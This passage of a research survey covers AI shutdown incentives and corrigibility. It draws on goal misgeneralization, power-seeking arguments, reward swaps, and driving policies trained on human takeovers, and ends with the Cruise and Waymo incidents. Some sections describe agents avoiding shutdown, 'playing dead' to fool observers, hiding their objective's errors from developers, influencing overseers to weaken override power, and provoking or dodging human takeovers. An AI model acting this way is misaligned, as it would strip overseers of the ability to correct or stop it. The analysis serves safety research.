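*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on. In one experiment, the researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, even though the reward had been correct throughout training.

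Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere. A few well-chosen shutdown episodes might therefore be very effective. But an agent that misses the coin loses the whole reward, while an agent that tampers under an indifferent reward loses almost nothing.

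Langosco and colleagues also found that the two parts of their agent had learned different goals. The policy, which chose actions, had learned to move right, while the part that estimated values had learned to assign high value to a location. Accurate value estimates for shutdown would therefore not prove that the policy acts on them.

More recent work looks for training situations that distinguish between the possible goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses an adversary that selects levels where the agent's regret, the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward it gets, is highest. A rare level with a misplaced coin barely affects the average reward, but an agent that runs past the coin has high regret there, so the adversary keeps selecting that level. This reduces misgeneralization. The method works poorly with an indifferent reward,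 however, because an agent that tampers has regret equal only to the reward it loses in the act of tampering, so the adversary would select almost any other level instead.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether researchers can predict an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar environments from its training. It covers more than 100 training procedures and tests each resulting agent in more than 250 such environments. It notes that researchers know comparatively little about how successive stages of training combine, which matters for any agent that developers train again after teaching it to accept shutdown.

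### Counting the goals that avoid shutdown

If several objectives fit the data, one way to guess which one an agent will have is to count them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, hold the environment fixed and vary which states earn which rewards. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward settles in the best state or cycle of states it can reach. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, and there are usually many other places to settle. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards of shutdown and another such place makes that place best instead. Most rearrangements of the rewards therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, dying at once leads to one final screen, while surviving leaves thousands of possible outcomes.

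Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the agent doesn't have to be optimal. In their example, Pac-Man can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Only two of the six possible orders make death by the ghost the best outcome. The same count applies to any "retargetable" decision rule, meaning one that can be redirected from one outcome to others by changing its settings. Some rules that learn by trial and error qualify, but a rule that always chooses the ghost does not.

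A weak learner may not be retargetable either. DQN, an early deep-learning version of Q-learning, couldn't find its way out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no reward for items in other rooms could make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms are more retargetable. If so, agents would tend to avoid shutdown more as they became more capable.

A player's chance of surviving random choices depends on whether it chooses among final outcomes or among moves. Suppose only one of five available moves keeps the player alive. If it picks a final outcome at random, it will usually survive, because most outcomes require survival, but if it picks a move at random, it will die four times in five.

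Neither result establishes how likely a trained agent is to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues note that some rearrangements of the rewards may be more likely than others, and that designers try to specify good rewards. Turner and Tadepalli add that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations.

### Swapping two rewards

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply the counting argument to training. They define the training-compatible goals as the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in its training states is optimal. For CoinRun, these include rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level. They assume that the agent learns one of the compatible goals at random.

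The agent then comes to a new state, where it can shut down or continue. It has never visited the shutdown state or any other state it can now reach, and no reward is negative. The shutdown state gives its reward, T, only once. A recurrent state, to which the agent can keep returning, gives a reward of R on every visit. Let V be the expected number of visits to the recurrent state, with later visits discounted by γ. If γ is high enough, V is greater than 1, and the argument runs as follows:

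1. Suppose a compatible goal makes shutdown the best choice. Then T is at least V × R, so T is greater than R.
2. Swap the two rewards. The agent visited neither state in training, so the new goal fits the training data equally well.
3. Returning to the recurrent state is now worth V × T, while shutdown is worth only R. The agent avoids shutdown.

For example, let V be 10, T be 12 and R be 1. Shutdown is worth 12 and continuing is worth 10, so the agent shuts down. After the swap, shutdown is worth 1 and continuing is worth 120, so the agent avoids shutdown. But the swap doesn't always make an agent that avoids shutdown accept it. If T is 5 and R is 6, the agent avoids shutdown both before and after the swap.

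With n suitable recurrent states, each goal that favours shutdown has n different counterparts that avoid it. At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% with nine such states. More states qualify when the agent looks further ahead. A state where the agent can stay permanently qualifies if the agent can reach it within 22 steps when γ is 0.9, or within 459 steps when γ is 0.99.

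The assumption that no reward is negative also affects the result. The last two columns below were calculated for this report and don't come from the paper. The calculation assumes that γ is 0.9, that each reward is drawn independently and uniformly from the stated range, and that the agent can move straight to any recurrent state and stay there.

| Recurrent states | Minimum share of goals that avoid shutdown, by the theorem | Share with rewards from 0 to 1 | Share with rewards from −1 to 1 |
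|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 99.7% | 75% |
| 5 | 83% | over 99.99% | 97% |

If rewards can be positive or negative, the agent shuts down mainly when every alternative has a negative reward. Having only negative alternatives becomes rare as their number grows.

Experience of shutdown during training can block the swap, because a different reward for shutdown may no longer fit the data. But it doesn't determine the rewards of unvisited states. Suppose a shutdown-seeking agent has learned that shutdown is worth 12, so it prefers shutdown only if no state gives more than 1.2 per step. If the learned reward for one new recurrent state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12, there is a 90% chance that the agent will keep running instead. Its preference for shutdown therefore depends on learned rewards staying within their intended range in unfamiliar states.

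### Are compatible goals equally likely?

Thorstad rejects the assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal compatible with its training. He describes someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. They could steal it, kill it or use it to scare children, but these options don't make them much less likely to walk away, because they have already learned about theft and cruelty from other cases. Similarly, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. An agent that has met similar requests may also comply with an unfamiliar request to shut down, especially if it is urgent and well justified.

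Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues supports Thorstad's claim that the goals compatible with training aren't equally likely. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well during training, but the agent chose the yellow gem 89% of the time.

However, the researchers hadn't intended the agent to prefer colour to shape. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or that provide reward more often. In another experiment, they rewarded agents for opening chests, which required keys, and the agents collected more keys than they could use. Staying switched on is also a step towards almost every reward, so an agent might learn to value it in the same way.

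Thorstad's objection shows that n/(n + 1) is not a valid estimate of probability, but unequal odds alone do not make an agent safe. If a goal favouring shutdown is k times as likely as each of its n counterparts, the agent shuts down with probability k/(k + n). With nine counterparts, k must exceed 1,161 for the agent to ignore fewer than one request in 130, the limit given earlier for a possible harm of 3,000.

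Such a large factor is plausible when a request closely resembles those in training, but less so when training included few shutdown requests. Thorstad accepts that this is a reasonable concern about current practice. The outcome also depends on which training cases the request resembles. An agent could treat the request as an instruction to follow, or as an obstacle that it has learned to work around, like a failed command.

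*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* gives conditions under which good behaviour carries over to similar environments. Suppose every agent close enough to optimal for a known reward shuts down within N steps on average. In a sufficiently similar environment, agents twice as close to optimal shut down within N + 1 steps. The proof requires that no other state closely resembles shutdown.

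Without this condition, an arbitrarily small change can remove the guarantee. Suppose the agent can enter a dormant state that it has a 0.1% chance of leaving at each step. It stays there for about 1,000 steps on average, so someone who watches for 100 steps has only about a 10% chance of seeing it wake. The paper calls this "playing dead". The paper also bounds how much a small change in a language model's inputs can lower its probability of shutting down, but the bound may cover only changes too small for it to be useful.

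### Human override as a cost

The argument in *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) concerns an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no benefit in being corrected, and it doesn't involve counting goals. People who can override the agent may make it abandon its goal, so their power to do so lowers the expected achievement of almost any goal.

A goal that includes human welfare gives the agent a reason not to harm people, but Clark argues that it doesn't protect their power to override the agent. The agent could make itself indispensable or influence the few people who control it. If the goal adds up everyone's welfare, harm to a few overseers hardly changes the total. Under Clark's assumptions, this harm deters the agent only if the overseers' share of the population is at least as large as the share of its goal that the agent would recover by influencing them. If it would recover 1%,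 then at least 80 million people in a population of eight billion would have to hold the power to override.

This argument assumes nothing about how likely each goal is, so Thorstad's objection to equal likelihood doesn't affect it. But Clark shows only that the incentive exists, not that it is large. The agent acts on the incentive only if it can weaken human control in a way that gains it more than it loses. Clark also accepts that researchers dispute how many agents have settled goals, and cites the philosopher Gallow, who concludes that an agent with randomly chosen desires has no better than even odds of promoting its own survival.

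The incentive can reverse if the agent expects people to correct its mistakes, as in the off-switch game.

### Whether approximate corrigibility corrects itself

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered a more hopeful view in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*. He argued that a roughly corrigible agent would help its overseers stay in control, including by helping them find and correct its remaining flaws. Developers would then only have to get close enough to the right disposition, because the agent's corrigibility would improve over time. Christiano calls the set of suitable starting points a "broad basin of attraction".

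A simple model, not taken from any of the papers, shows what this requires. Let e be the agent's distance from the intended disposition. In each round, its reports allow developers to remove a fraction r of the error, and further training adds an error of d. If r is always 0.5 and d is 0.01, the error settles at d/r = 0.02 wherever it starts. But a less corrigible agent will probably report less. If r is 0.5 − e, the result depends on the starting point:

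| Error added in each round | Error settles at | Error grows if it starts above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 0.07 | never settles | any value |

The agent must first be able to recognize its errors. If the coin was always at the end of the level in training, an agent that learned to run to the end has no internal sign that the coin was the intended goal. At best, it could notice that two goals that led to the same behavior in training now require different actions, and ask which one people intended.

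A corrigible agent must also report errors that its overseers can't find. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that, even when the labels are always correct, an agent may learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal on the training data. Training an agent to report its flaws leaves the same ambiguity, because an honest agent and one that reports only what people would notice score equally well wherever people can check. The disposition to report flaws, which is meant to correct misgeneralization, can therefore misgeneralize too.

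The agent's objective must also give it a reason to accept correction, because indifference to shutdown doesn't. In the running example, an agent whose compensation is 2 too high presses its own button and scores 11. If developers corrected the compensation, the agent would leave the button alone and score only 10.6 by its present objective, so it has a reason to hide the mistake. An agent in the off-switch game has a reason to seek correction, but only while it is unsure of its objective and considers people reliable enough.

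The evidence covers only parts of the process. Milli and colleagues' simulated agents could sometimes detect that their models of human preferences were faulty. The CoinRun results show that a small amount of new data can correct a wrong goal, but the researchers found that problem themselves. Evidence on later training is less encouraging. When Cullen and colleagues trained a language model with an ordinary reward, the little randomness it had shown in choosing between early and late shutdown almost disappeared.

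## Driving policies trained on human takeovers

In a takeover, the person supervising the car steers or brakes in the driving policy's place. Developers also call this an intervention or a disengagement. Takeovers may happen many times in an hour of training, whereas shutdown requests are rare in most training data.

A takeover is milder than a shutdown, since the car usually keeps driving afterwards, but it raises a similar problem. Developers want the policy to drive better so that people have less reason to override it. Training may instead teach the policy to avoid overrides, whether or not it drives well. The outcome depends on whether training treats a takeover as the end of an episode, a demonstration or a penalty.

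### Takeovers that end the episode

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues used the simplest method in an early experiment, *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018). They trained a small electric car to follow a 250-metre private road using one camera. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took control, so the total reward corresponded to the distance travelled before a takeover. After 11 training episodes, or 15 minutes of training, the best policy drove the whole road without a takeover. A policy that only drove straight ahead averaged 23 metres between takeovers.

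Standing still earned nothing under this reward, so the policy had to drive to earn any. The learning rule was similar to Q-learning, but its update assigned a value of zero to everything after a takeover. The policy therefore had a reason to avoid takeovers for their own sake, as did the policy whose episodes ended with emergency stops.

The strength of this incentive depends on the discount factor. Suppose the car earns 1 per step at full speed, with a 5% chance of a takeover after each step, or 0.5 per step at half speed, with no takeovers. With γ at 0.9, the value Kendall and colleagues used, full speed is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 6.9, and half speed is worth 5. With γ at 0.99, full speed is worth about 17 and half speed 50, so the policy slows down.

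Slowing down is good driving if the takeovers prevent accidents. But the same reward would train the policy to avoid any place where people tend to take over. Kendall and colleagues acknowledged that their agent might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain.

Some takeovers have nothing to do with bad driving, for example when another driver wants to use the road. The safety driver could "undo" such an episode, which removed it from training and restored the earlier policy. This prevents the policy from learning to avoid those takeovers, but only if the safety driver correctly judges which ones to remove.

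### Takeovers as demonstrations

A takeover also shows what the person would have done. Developers can add the person's steering and braking to the training data and teach the policy to imitate them.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, tested two methods of learning from human takeovers in a driving simulator. One added the human driving to the data without giving it special weight, and its policy reached the destination in 4% of test episodes. The other gave takeovers more weight, and its policy reached the destination in 64%. Each result comes from a single training run.

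Pure imitation doesn't create an incentive to avoid takeovers. The training error measures how far the policy's action is from the person's, not how many takeovers occur. A policy that imitates well will probably need fewer takeovers, but preventing a person from taking over wouldn't reduce its training error.

The weakness of training a policy to imitate human takeovers is that it copies how people behave in emergencies. Li and colleagues found that their agents, which learned partly from demonstrations, drove slowly and often gave way at junctions. They attributed this to the human driver, who usually slowed the car down when taking over.

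People may also correct the car badly. *RLIF* (2023) therefore uses the decision to intervene as the reward signal, without assuming that the person's driving is the best available. This allows the policy to become better than the person, but its training objective is to avoid interventions.

### Takeovers as costs

Li and colleagues' method, HACO, trains a driving policy on human takeovers without a reward for progress or safe driving. It uses the person's demonstrations to learn a value function that scores their action above the one they overrode. It also encourages the policy to vary its actions where the person permits it, and penalizes expected future takeovers.

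The cost of a takeover is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the policy's action and the person's, where each action combines steering and acceleration. The cost is 0 if the two actions point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. With no steering, for example, it is 0 if both brake and 2 if the policy accelerates while the person brakes. The method applies the cost only at the first step of a takeover.

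This helps because people react late. A policy might make a dangerous move and start to correct it before the person takes over. A constant cost would penalize the correction, while the cosine cost would be close to 0 because the person is making the same correction.

Training took about 50 minutes, and the person drove for roughly 8,300 of the 30,000 steps. The policy then succeeded in 83% of test episodes, on roads it had not seen and without a human supervisor. When Li and colleagues replaced the cosine cost with a constant cost of 1 per takeover, the agent learned to stay at its starting point, and its success rate fell to zero.

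In *HAIM-DRL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) added a penalty to this method for disturbing the traffic behind the car. They used the same simulator, MetaDrive, with one experienced driver supervising. They also found that the agent stayed at its starting point when every takeover had a constant penalty of 1.

| Training method | Success rate, 2022 experiment | Success rate, 2024 experiment |
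|---|---|---|
| Full method with cosine cost | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant cost of 1 per takeover | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| No takeover cost | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Full method with less frequent takeovers | 0.397 | 0.397 |

Without a penalty for takeovers, the agents instead drove towards the edge of the road. The value function had learned from the person's rescues as well as the policy's driving, so it assigned a high value to provoking a rescue. Like a shutdown-seeking agent, the policy had an incentive to misbehave until someone intervened.

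In the main simulator, each paper trained its full method three times but ran each modified version only once. The second experiment is also weak as independent confirmation, because it reuses most of the first method. The two sets of results are remarkably close for single runs with a human driver.

### When standing still is optimal

Li and colleagues blame mistimed takeovers for the agent staying still. A small calculation, not taken from either paper, suggests that a constant cost could keep the agent still even if the takeovers were perfectly timed.

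Suppose a car chooses between driving and standing still at every step. While it drives, a person takes over with probability q per step, at a cost of 1. The person leaves a stationary car alone. With γ at 0.99, as in HACO, and q at 5%, the two choices are worth:

- standing still: 0
- driving: −0.05/(1 − 0.99) = −5

If the policy's only objective is to minimize takeover penalties, standing still is optimal for any q above 0, even if driving would require only one takeover in a million steps.

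Now add a progress reward b for each step of driving. Driving is worth (b − q)/(1 − γ), so the policy drives only if b is greater than q. The discount factor doesn't affect this threshold. If the average takeover cost is k instead of 1, the threshold becomes q × k:

| Chance of a takeover per step | Progress reward needed at a cost of 1 | Progress reward needed at an average cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
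| 30% | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The last column shows how the cosine cost can help without removing the incentive. Standing still would remain optimal if nothing rewarded driving, but a much smaller reward is enough to get the car moving. HACO's learned value function partly provides this reward by scoring the person's actions highly. Huang and colleagues claim only that the cosine cost helps mitigate the problem.

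A reward large enough to make driving worthwhile for a skilled policy may be too small for an untrained one. With b at 0.1, driving has a value of 9 for a policy that needs a takeover in 1% of steps, but −20 for one that needs a takeover in 30%. An untrained policy may therefore learn to stand still before it drives well enough for driving to have a positive value.

The person's response to a stationary car also matters. If they take over with probability s per step to get it moving, driving is better than waiting whenever b + s is greater than q. If they always wait for the car to set off, s is zero and training does not penalise waiting.

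If the policy is rewarded only at the destination, longer trips also need a much larger reward to be worthwhile. With q at 5%, a constant cost of 1 and γ at 0.99, the reward must exceed 8.7 for a 100-step trip and 97 for a 300-step trip, because the longer trip involves more takeovers and the policy discounts its final reward more heavily.

### Balancing the cost with the task

*Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) subtracts a fixed penalty from an ordinary driving reward at the start of each takeover. This is the mixed case in the table, so the method's effect depends on the size of the penalty relative to the driving reward.

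*Res-HIL* (2026), a method for robot hands, penalizes the several steps before a human intervention, with the largest penalty on the last step. It scales the penalty to the task reward and applies it only before a limited number of interventions in each episode.

For example, suppose success is worth 1 and the three steps before an intervention carry penalties of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1. Without discounting, the penalties for ten interventions add up to 1.75, more than success is worth. If the penalty applies only to the first three interventions, the total is at most 0.525, so finishing the task remains worthwhile. *Res-HIL* also penalizes failed episodes, so a robot can't avoid all penalties by doing nothing. The disadvantage of the limit is that further interventions in an episode carry no penalty once the robot has reached it.

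### What the cost leaves out

A takeover penalty reflects how often a person overrides the policy, which can differ from how dangerously it drives. Suppose a nervous supervisor takes over at 30% of junctions, although the car would have crashed at only 1%. If going through the junction gains 0.2 over a detour and each takeover carries a penalty of 1, the policy takes the detour, because the expected penalty of 0.3 exceeds the gain. With a supervisor who took over at fewer than 20% of junctions, the policy would have learned to go through.

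Dangers that the supervisor misses have the opposite effect. If two manoeuvres are equally dangerous but the supervisor notices the danger in only one, the policy learns to prefer the other. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training favours actions that lead to fewer takeovers, and vigilance weakens as a result.

Supervision can still make training safer. Suppose that at each step, the probability that the person takes over and drives unsafely is at most ε, and the probability that the policy acts unsafely without the person intervening is at most κ. The probability of an unsafe action at each step is then at most ε + κ, and the discounted sum of these probabilities is at most (ε + κ)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If ε and κ are both 0.001 and γ is 0.99, the second bound is 0.2.

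Li and colleagues prove a related bound, but their formula measures κ by the size of the set of unsafe actions that the person permits. Even if that set contains only 0.1% of the possible actions, a policy that always chooses from it is unsafe at every step. The bound therefore has to use the probability that the current policy takes an unsafe action that the person permits, and developers have to measure this probability again as the policy changes. The bound also covers only the supervised car, not the policy driving alone.

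### Learning from disengagement records

Two methods from 2025 use takeovers that happened on public roads, and neither penalizes the policy for them.

*DTCCL* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts with a bus-driving policy trained by imitation on about a million samples of human driving. Whenever a safety driver takes over, the bus records the scene and the driver's actions. Yang and colleagues then replay the scene in simulation to check whether the policy really fails there. This check left 756 cases for training.

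The policy then learns to imitate the driver's corrections. The method also creates safe and unsafe altered versions of each scene, and trains the network to represent the safe ones like the original and the unsafe ones differently. Another loss term keeps the new policy close to the old one so that training doesn't degrade its driving elsewhere.

In simulated tests on more than 2,500 past disengagements, the overall driving score rose from 44.56 to 69.66. Imitating the corrections without the additional training raised it only to 51.53. The paper gives the improvement as 48.6%, but these scores imply 56% over the original policy and 35% over plain imitation. The route-progress score also rose, from 41 to 75, so the policy didn't become safer by standing still.

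In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use takeovers to choose situations for reinforcement learning. They analysed 2,843 robotaxi disengagements in Beijing and Guangzhou and reconstructed examples in a simulator. Their program works backwards from each takeover to find when another road user first moved in a way the policy had rarely encountered. It then trains the policy on variations of that situation, with rewards for speed and progress and a penalty for collisions.

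The researchers trained on fewer than 5% of the reconstructed cases and compared the result with a policy trained on exact replays:

| Test situation | Training method | Passed | Collided | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or cyclist rushes across | Exact replay | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist rushes across | DRARL | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Vehicle suddenly cuts in | Exact replay | 58% | 42% | 0% |
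| Vehicle suddenly cuts in | DRARL | 81% | 6% | 13% |

The last column follows from the other two, because a case counts as passed if the car neither collides nor gets stuck. DRARL prevented most of the collisions, but some of the cars that would have crashed got stuck instead. This happened without a takeover cost, so avoiding collisions can also make a policy too cautious.

If the program finds no unusual behaviour by another road user, it classifies the takeover as casual and leaves it out of training. In a test of this step, it classified 92.5% of 2,400 frames correctly, but these frames came from normal driving, not real casual takeovers.

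The filter could also discard genuine failures. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a bus detected a red light but planned to drive through it. No other road user did anything strange, so DRARL's filter would probably classify the takeover as casual. Replaying the scene, as Yang and colleagues do, would reveal the failure.

### Whether an incentive remains

In both methods, takeovers determine what the policy practises, but the policy earns no reward for preventing them. DTCCL scores the policy on how closely it matches human driving, and DRARL trains it in a simulator where nobody can take over. Neither method gives the policy a direct reason to resist human control or teaches it to assist a takeover, so its behaviour towards a person who grabs the wheel depends on the rest of its training and on the car's controls.

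Developers can bring the incentive back when they choose which version to release. Zhou and colleagues cite an average of 47,000 kilometres per disengagement in the United States as a milestone for the industry. If a company tried many versions and kept the one with the fewest takeovers, it would favour versions that drive more safely, but also versions that take easier routes or are dangerous in ways supervisors overlook. Langlois and Everitt found the same kind of incentive in evolution strategies. Yang and colleagues instead require each new version to pass tests on ordinary driving and past disengagements before release.

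These papers give some insight into industry practice, since DRARL has authors at the ride-hailing company Didi and DTCCL has authors at the vehicle maker Dongfeng. But both report improvements only in simulation. Neither gives the rate of takeovers on the road before and after training, or describes how its company chooses which policies to put into regular service.

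## Stopping an automated vehicle on the road

In the formal models, shutdown is a single outcome with a known value, usually 0. That describes a parked car fairly well, but a car travelling at 65 mph has no action that leaves everyone unaffected. It has to be stopped somehow, and the risk depends on the method, the speed and the surrounding traffic.

### Ways to stop

An automated car can hand control to a driver, pull over, or stop in its lane. Someone can also cut its power. Handing over control works only if someone is ready to drive. Cutting the power stops the computer, but the car keeps rolling with nobody steering unless a separate system applies the brakes.

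Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, consider the hard shoulder the least risky place to stop on a motorway, and a motorway lane generally unsafe. Stopping in lane is less serious in towns, because the traffic is slower and drivers are more used to stationary cars. The energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed, so a car that hits a stationary one at 65 mph has nearly seven times as much energy as it would at 25 mph.

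A faulty car heading for the shoulder could swerve into another lane, or lose contact with its remote operator and stop somewhere worse. Kröger and Brettin's rankings are illustrative and aren't based on measured risks.

The car can also brake too hard or too gently. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) simulates a remotely driven car that loses its connection in city traffic and brakes in a straight line, with a human driver behind it. Braking immediately to a standstill caused many rear-end collisions. Braking more gently caused fewer but gives the car more time to hit something ahead. For one pair of vehicles, 63 of the starting situations ended in a collision even when the driver behind reacted instantly and both vehicles braked fully.

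### The minimal risk condition

Engineers call the stopped state a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a "stable, stopped condition". A user or the automated system may bring the vehicle to this condition to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. The manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to this condition is called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

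Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a "minimal risk condition" doesn't have to minimize risk in any objective sense. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, distinguish this condition from a safe state, in which the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. A car that has stopped in a motorway lane may be in a minimal risk condition without being in a safe state.

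California's Department of Motor Vehicles used to define the condition as a "low-risk operating condition". Its draft regulation from January, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), replaces this with SAE's definition, which contains no claim that the risk is low.

### The off-switch choice when stopping does harm

In the off-switch game, going ahead was worth U and being off was worth 0. Suppose instead that stopping is worth S, which can be negative and varies with the situation. A rational person lets the car continue when U is greater than S. If waiting for the person's decision takes no time, the agent gains

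Δ = E[max(U, S)] − max(E[U], E[S])

This is never negative, so an agent still has reason to defer to a person who never makes mistakes. But human mistakes weaken that reason much faster than before.

In the earlier ±10 example, an agent that was 80% confident in its action would wait for a person who erred less than 20% of the time. The table extends the example to other values of S. The values are invented, and the person is equally likely to err whether the action is good or bad.

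| Possible situation | Value of stopping | Agent waits if the person's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| Car park | 0 | 20% |
| Road with a hard shoulder | −4 | 9.7% |
| Motorway lane | −8 | 2.7% |
| Motorway lane in fog | −12 | never waits |

As stopping becomes more harmful, a needless stop loses more and a justified stop saves less. In the last row, stopping is worse than continuing even if continuing goes badly.

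The agent has to estimate S, so errors in perception affect whether it defers. Suppose the person errs 5% of the time, and two agents have the same objective and the same opinion of the person. The agent that correctly values stopping at −4 defers to the person, but the one that mistakenly values it at −8 goes ahead.

A negative S also undermines caution, the condition that shutting down does no harm compared with never having run the agent. If the person is vigilant and the car is obedient, the outcome is still at least as good as if the car always stopped, but that guarantee is weak if always stopping would cause crashes. A car that refuses to stop in a motorway lane may be right to refuse, so the refusal alone isn't evidence that it is trying to stay switched on.

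### A pullover with a pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructs what happened from two investigation reports that Cruise released, measuring time from the taxi's first contact with the pedestrian:

- 0 seconds: the taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her.
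- 1.78 seconds: the taxi stops.
- 1.83 seconds: it sets off again to pull over, and drags her about 20 feet.
- Within 5 seconds: remote staff connect and find it already pulling over.
- 8.8 seconds: it comes to its final stop.

Cruise reported that the software had classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the software didn't recognize that the car was already in the outermost lane.

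NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the US road safety regulator's investigation, describes the same defect, in which the software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023 and said the updated version would have kept the car stationary.

The car first misperceived the situation, and its supposedly harmless stop then caused further injury. A human was available within seconds, but the car had already moved. It was carrying out its own stopping routine rather than resisting shutdown, and nobody had ordered it to stay where it was.

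Suppose that after a collision, staying in the lane is worth −1, because the car blocks traffic and someone may hit it. Pulling over is worth −0.5 if nobody is trapped and −100 if somebody is. With these values, which are illustrative and not taken from any of the reports, pulling over is better only if the probability that somebody is trapped is below about 0.5%.

The Cruise car had little basis for such confidence. Its software had lost track of a pedestrian who had been a few feet away, and one of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Koopman recommends that a car locate every vulnerable road user before it moves again, and thinks a brief wait for remote staff is justified.

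He also suggests that heavy criticism of Cruise's taxis for stopping and blocking traffic may have encouraged its engineers to design the cars to get out of the way quickly. His evidence is limited because parts of the technical report are redacted, and he advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

### A fleet waiting for answers

The opposite problem occurred on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and blocked streets. Fortune (2025) describes videos of some stopped in the middle of junctions, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

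According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But they sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Waymo acknowledges that the delayed answers added to the congestion.

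Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut knocked out mobile networks, and emphasizes the danger when cars lose contact with remote staff. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. On either explanation, the design failed because it depended on a human being available to answer. The stopped cars held up traffic, and Axios warns that hundreds of stationary taxis could block emergency vehicles in a disaster. This case also shows no sign of resistance to shutdown, because the cars were stopping when people wanted them to go.

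A backlog can form suddenly. Axios puts the San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars. The other figures in this example are invented. Suppose each car normally sends one question every two hours and the staff can answer 20 a minute. The fleet sends about 8 a minute, so hardly any cars wait. If each moving car starts sending a question every half hour, the fleet sends 33 a minute and a queue builds up. Stationary cars send no new questions, so the queue stops growing when 400 cars are waiting and the other 600 are sending 20 questions a minute. Each car then waits about 20 minutes for an answer.

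Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. The cars therefore defer less to people, whereas Koopman wants them to defer more after a collision. The two recommendations are compatible because the risks differ. A dark traffic light is a familiar situation that thousands of cars may encounter at once, while a car that has just hit someone can do severe harm by moving even a few feet.

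The power cut also shows that shutting down a fleet involves more than switching it off. When Waymo suspended its service, it first directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. If they had all stopped where they were, they would have blocked more streets.

### Whether supervisors can respond in time

Remote staff connected to the Cruise car within five seconds. A car travels about 56 metres in that time at 25 mph and 145 metres at 65 mph, and the operator then still has to understand the situation and choose what to do. The five-second figure comes from a single incident, so it is weak evidence of typical response times.

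Kröger and Brettin doubt that remote operators can do the job reliably. Operators must stay attentive through long uneventful periods and then suddenly make difficult decisions. An operator may be responsible for several cars and may be tired from shift work. Kröger and Brettin expect errors under these conditions, though fewer as operators gain experience. They base this prediction on the nature of the work and don't measure error rates.

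Operators also get most of their information about a stranded car from its own sensors, so a fault can mislead both the car and its supervisor. After the Cruise crash, the car first sent a three-second video of the collision, and later a 14-second one that left out the dragging. The live connection did show staff that the car was moving, but with only a recording they would have missed the dragging, which was the most important fact.

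The formal vigilance condition requires the human to request a stop whenever stopping is better *on the information available*. An operator who sees only the short video could satisfy this condition and still leave a person in danger. Designers therefore have to ensure that the operator is well informed as well as attentive.

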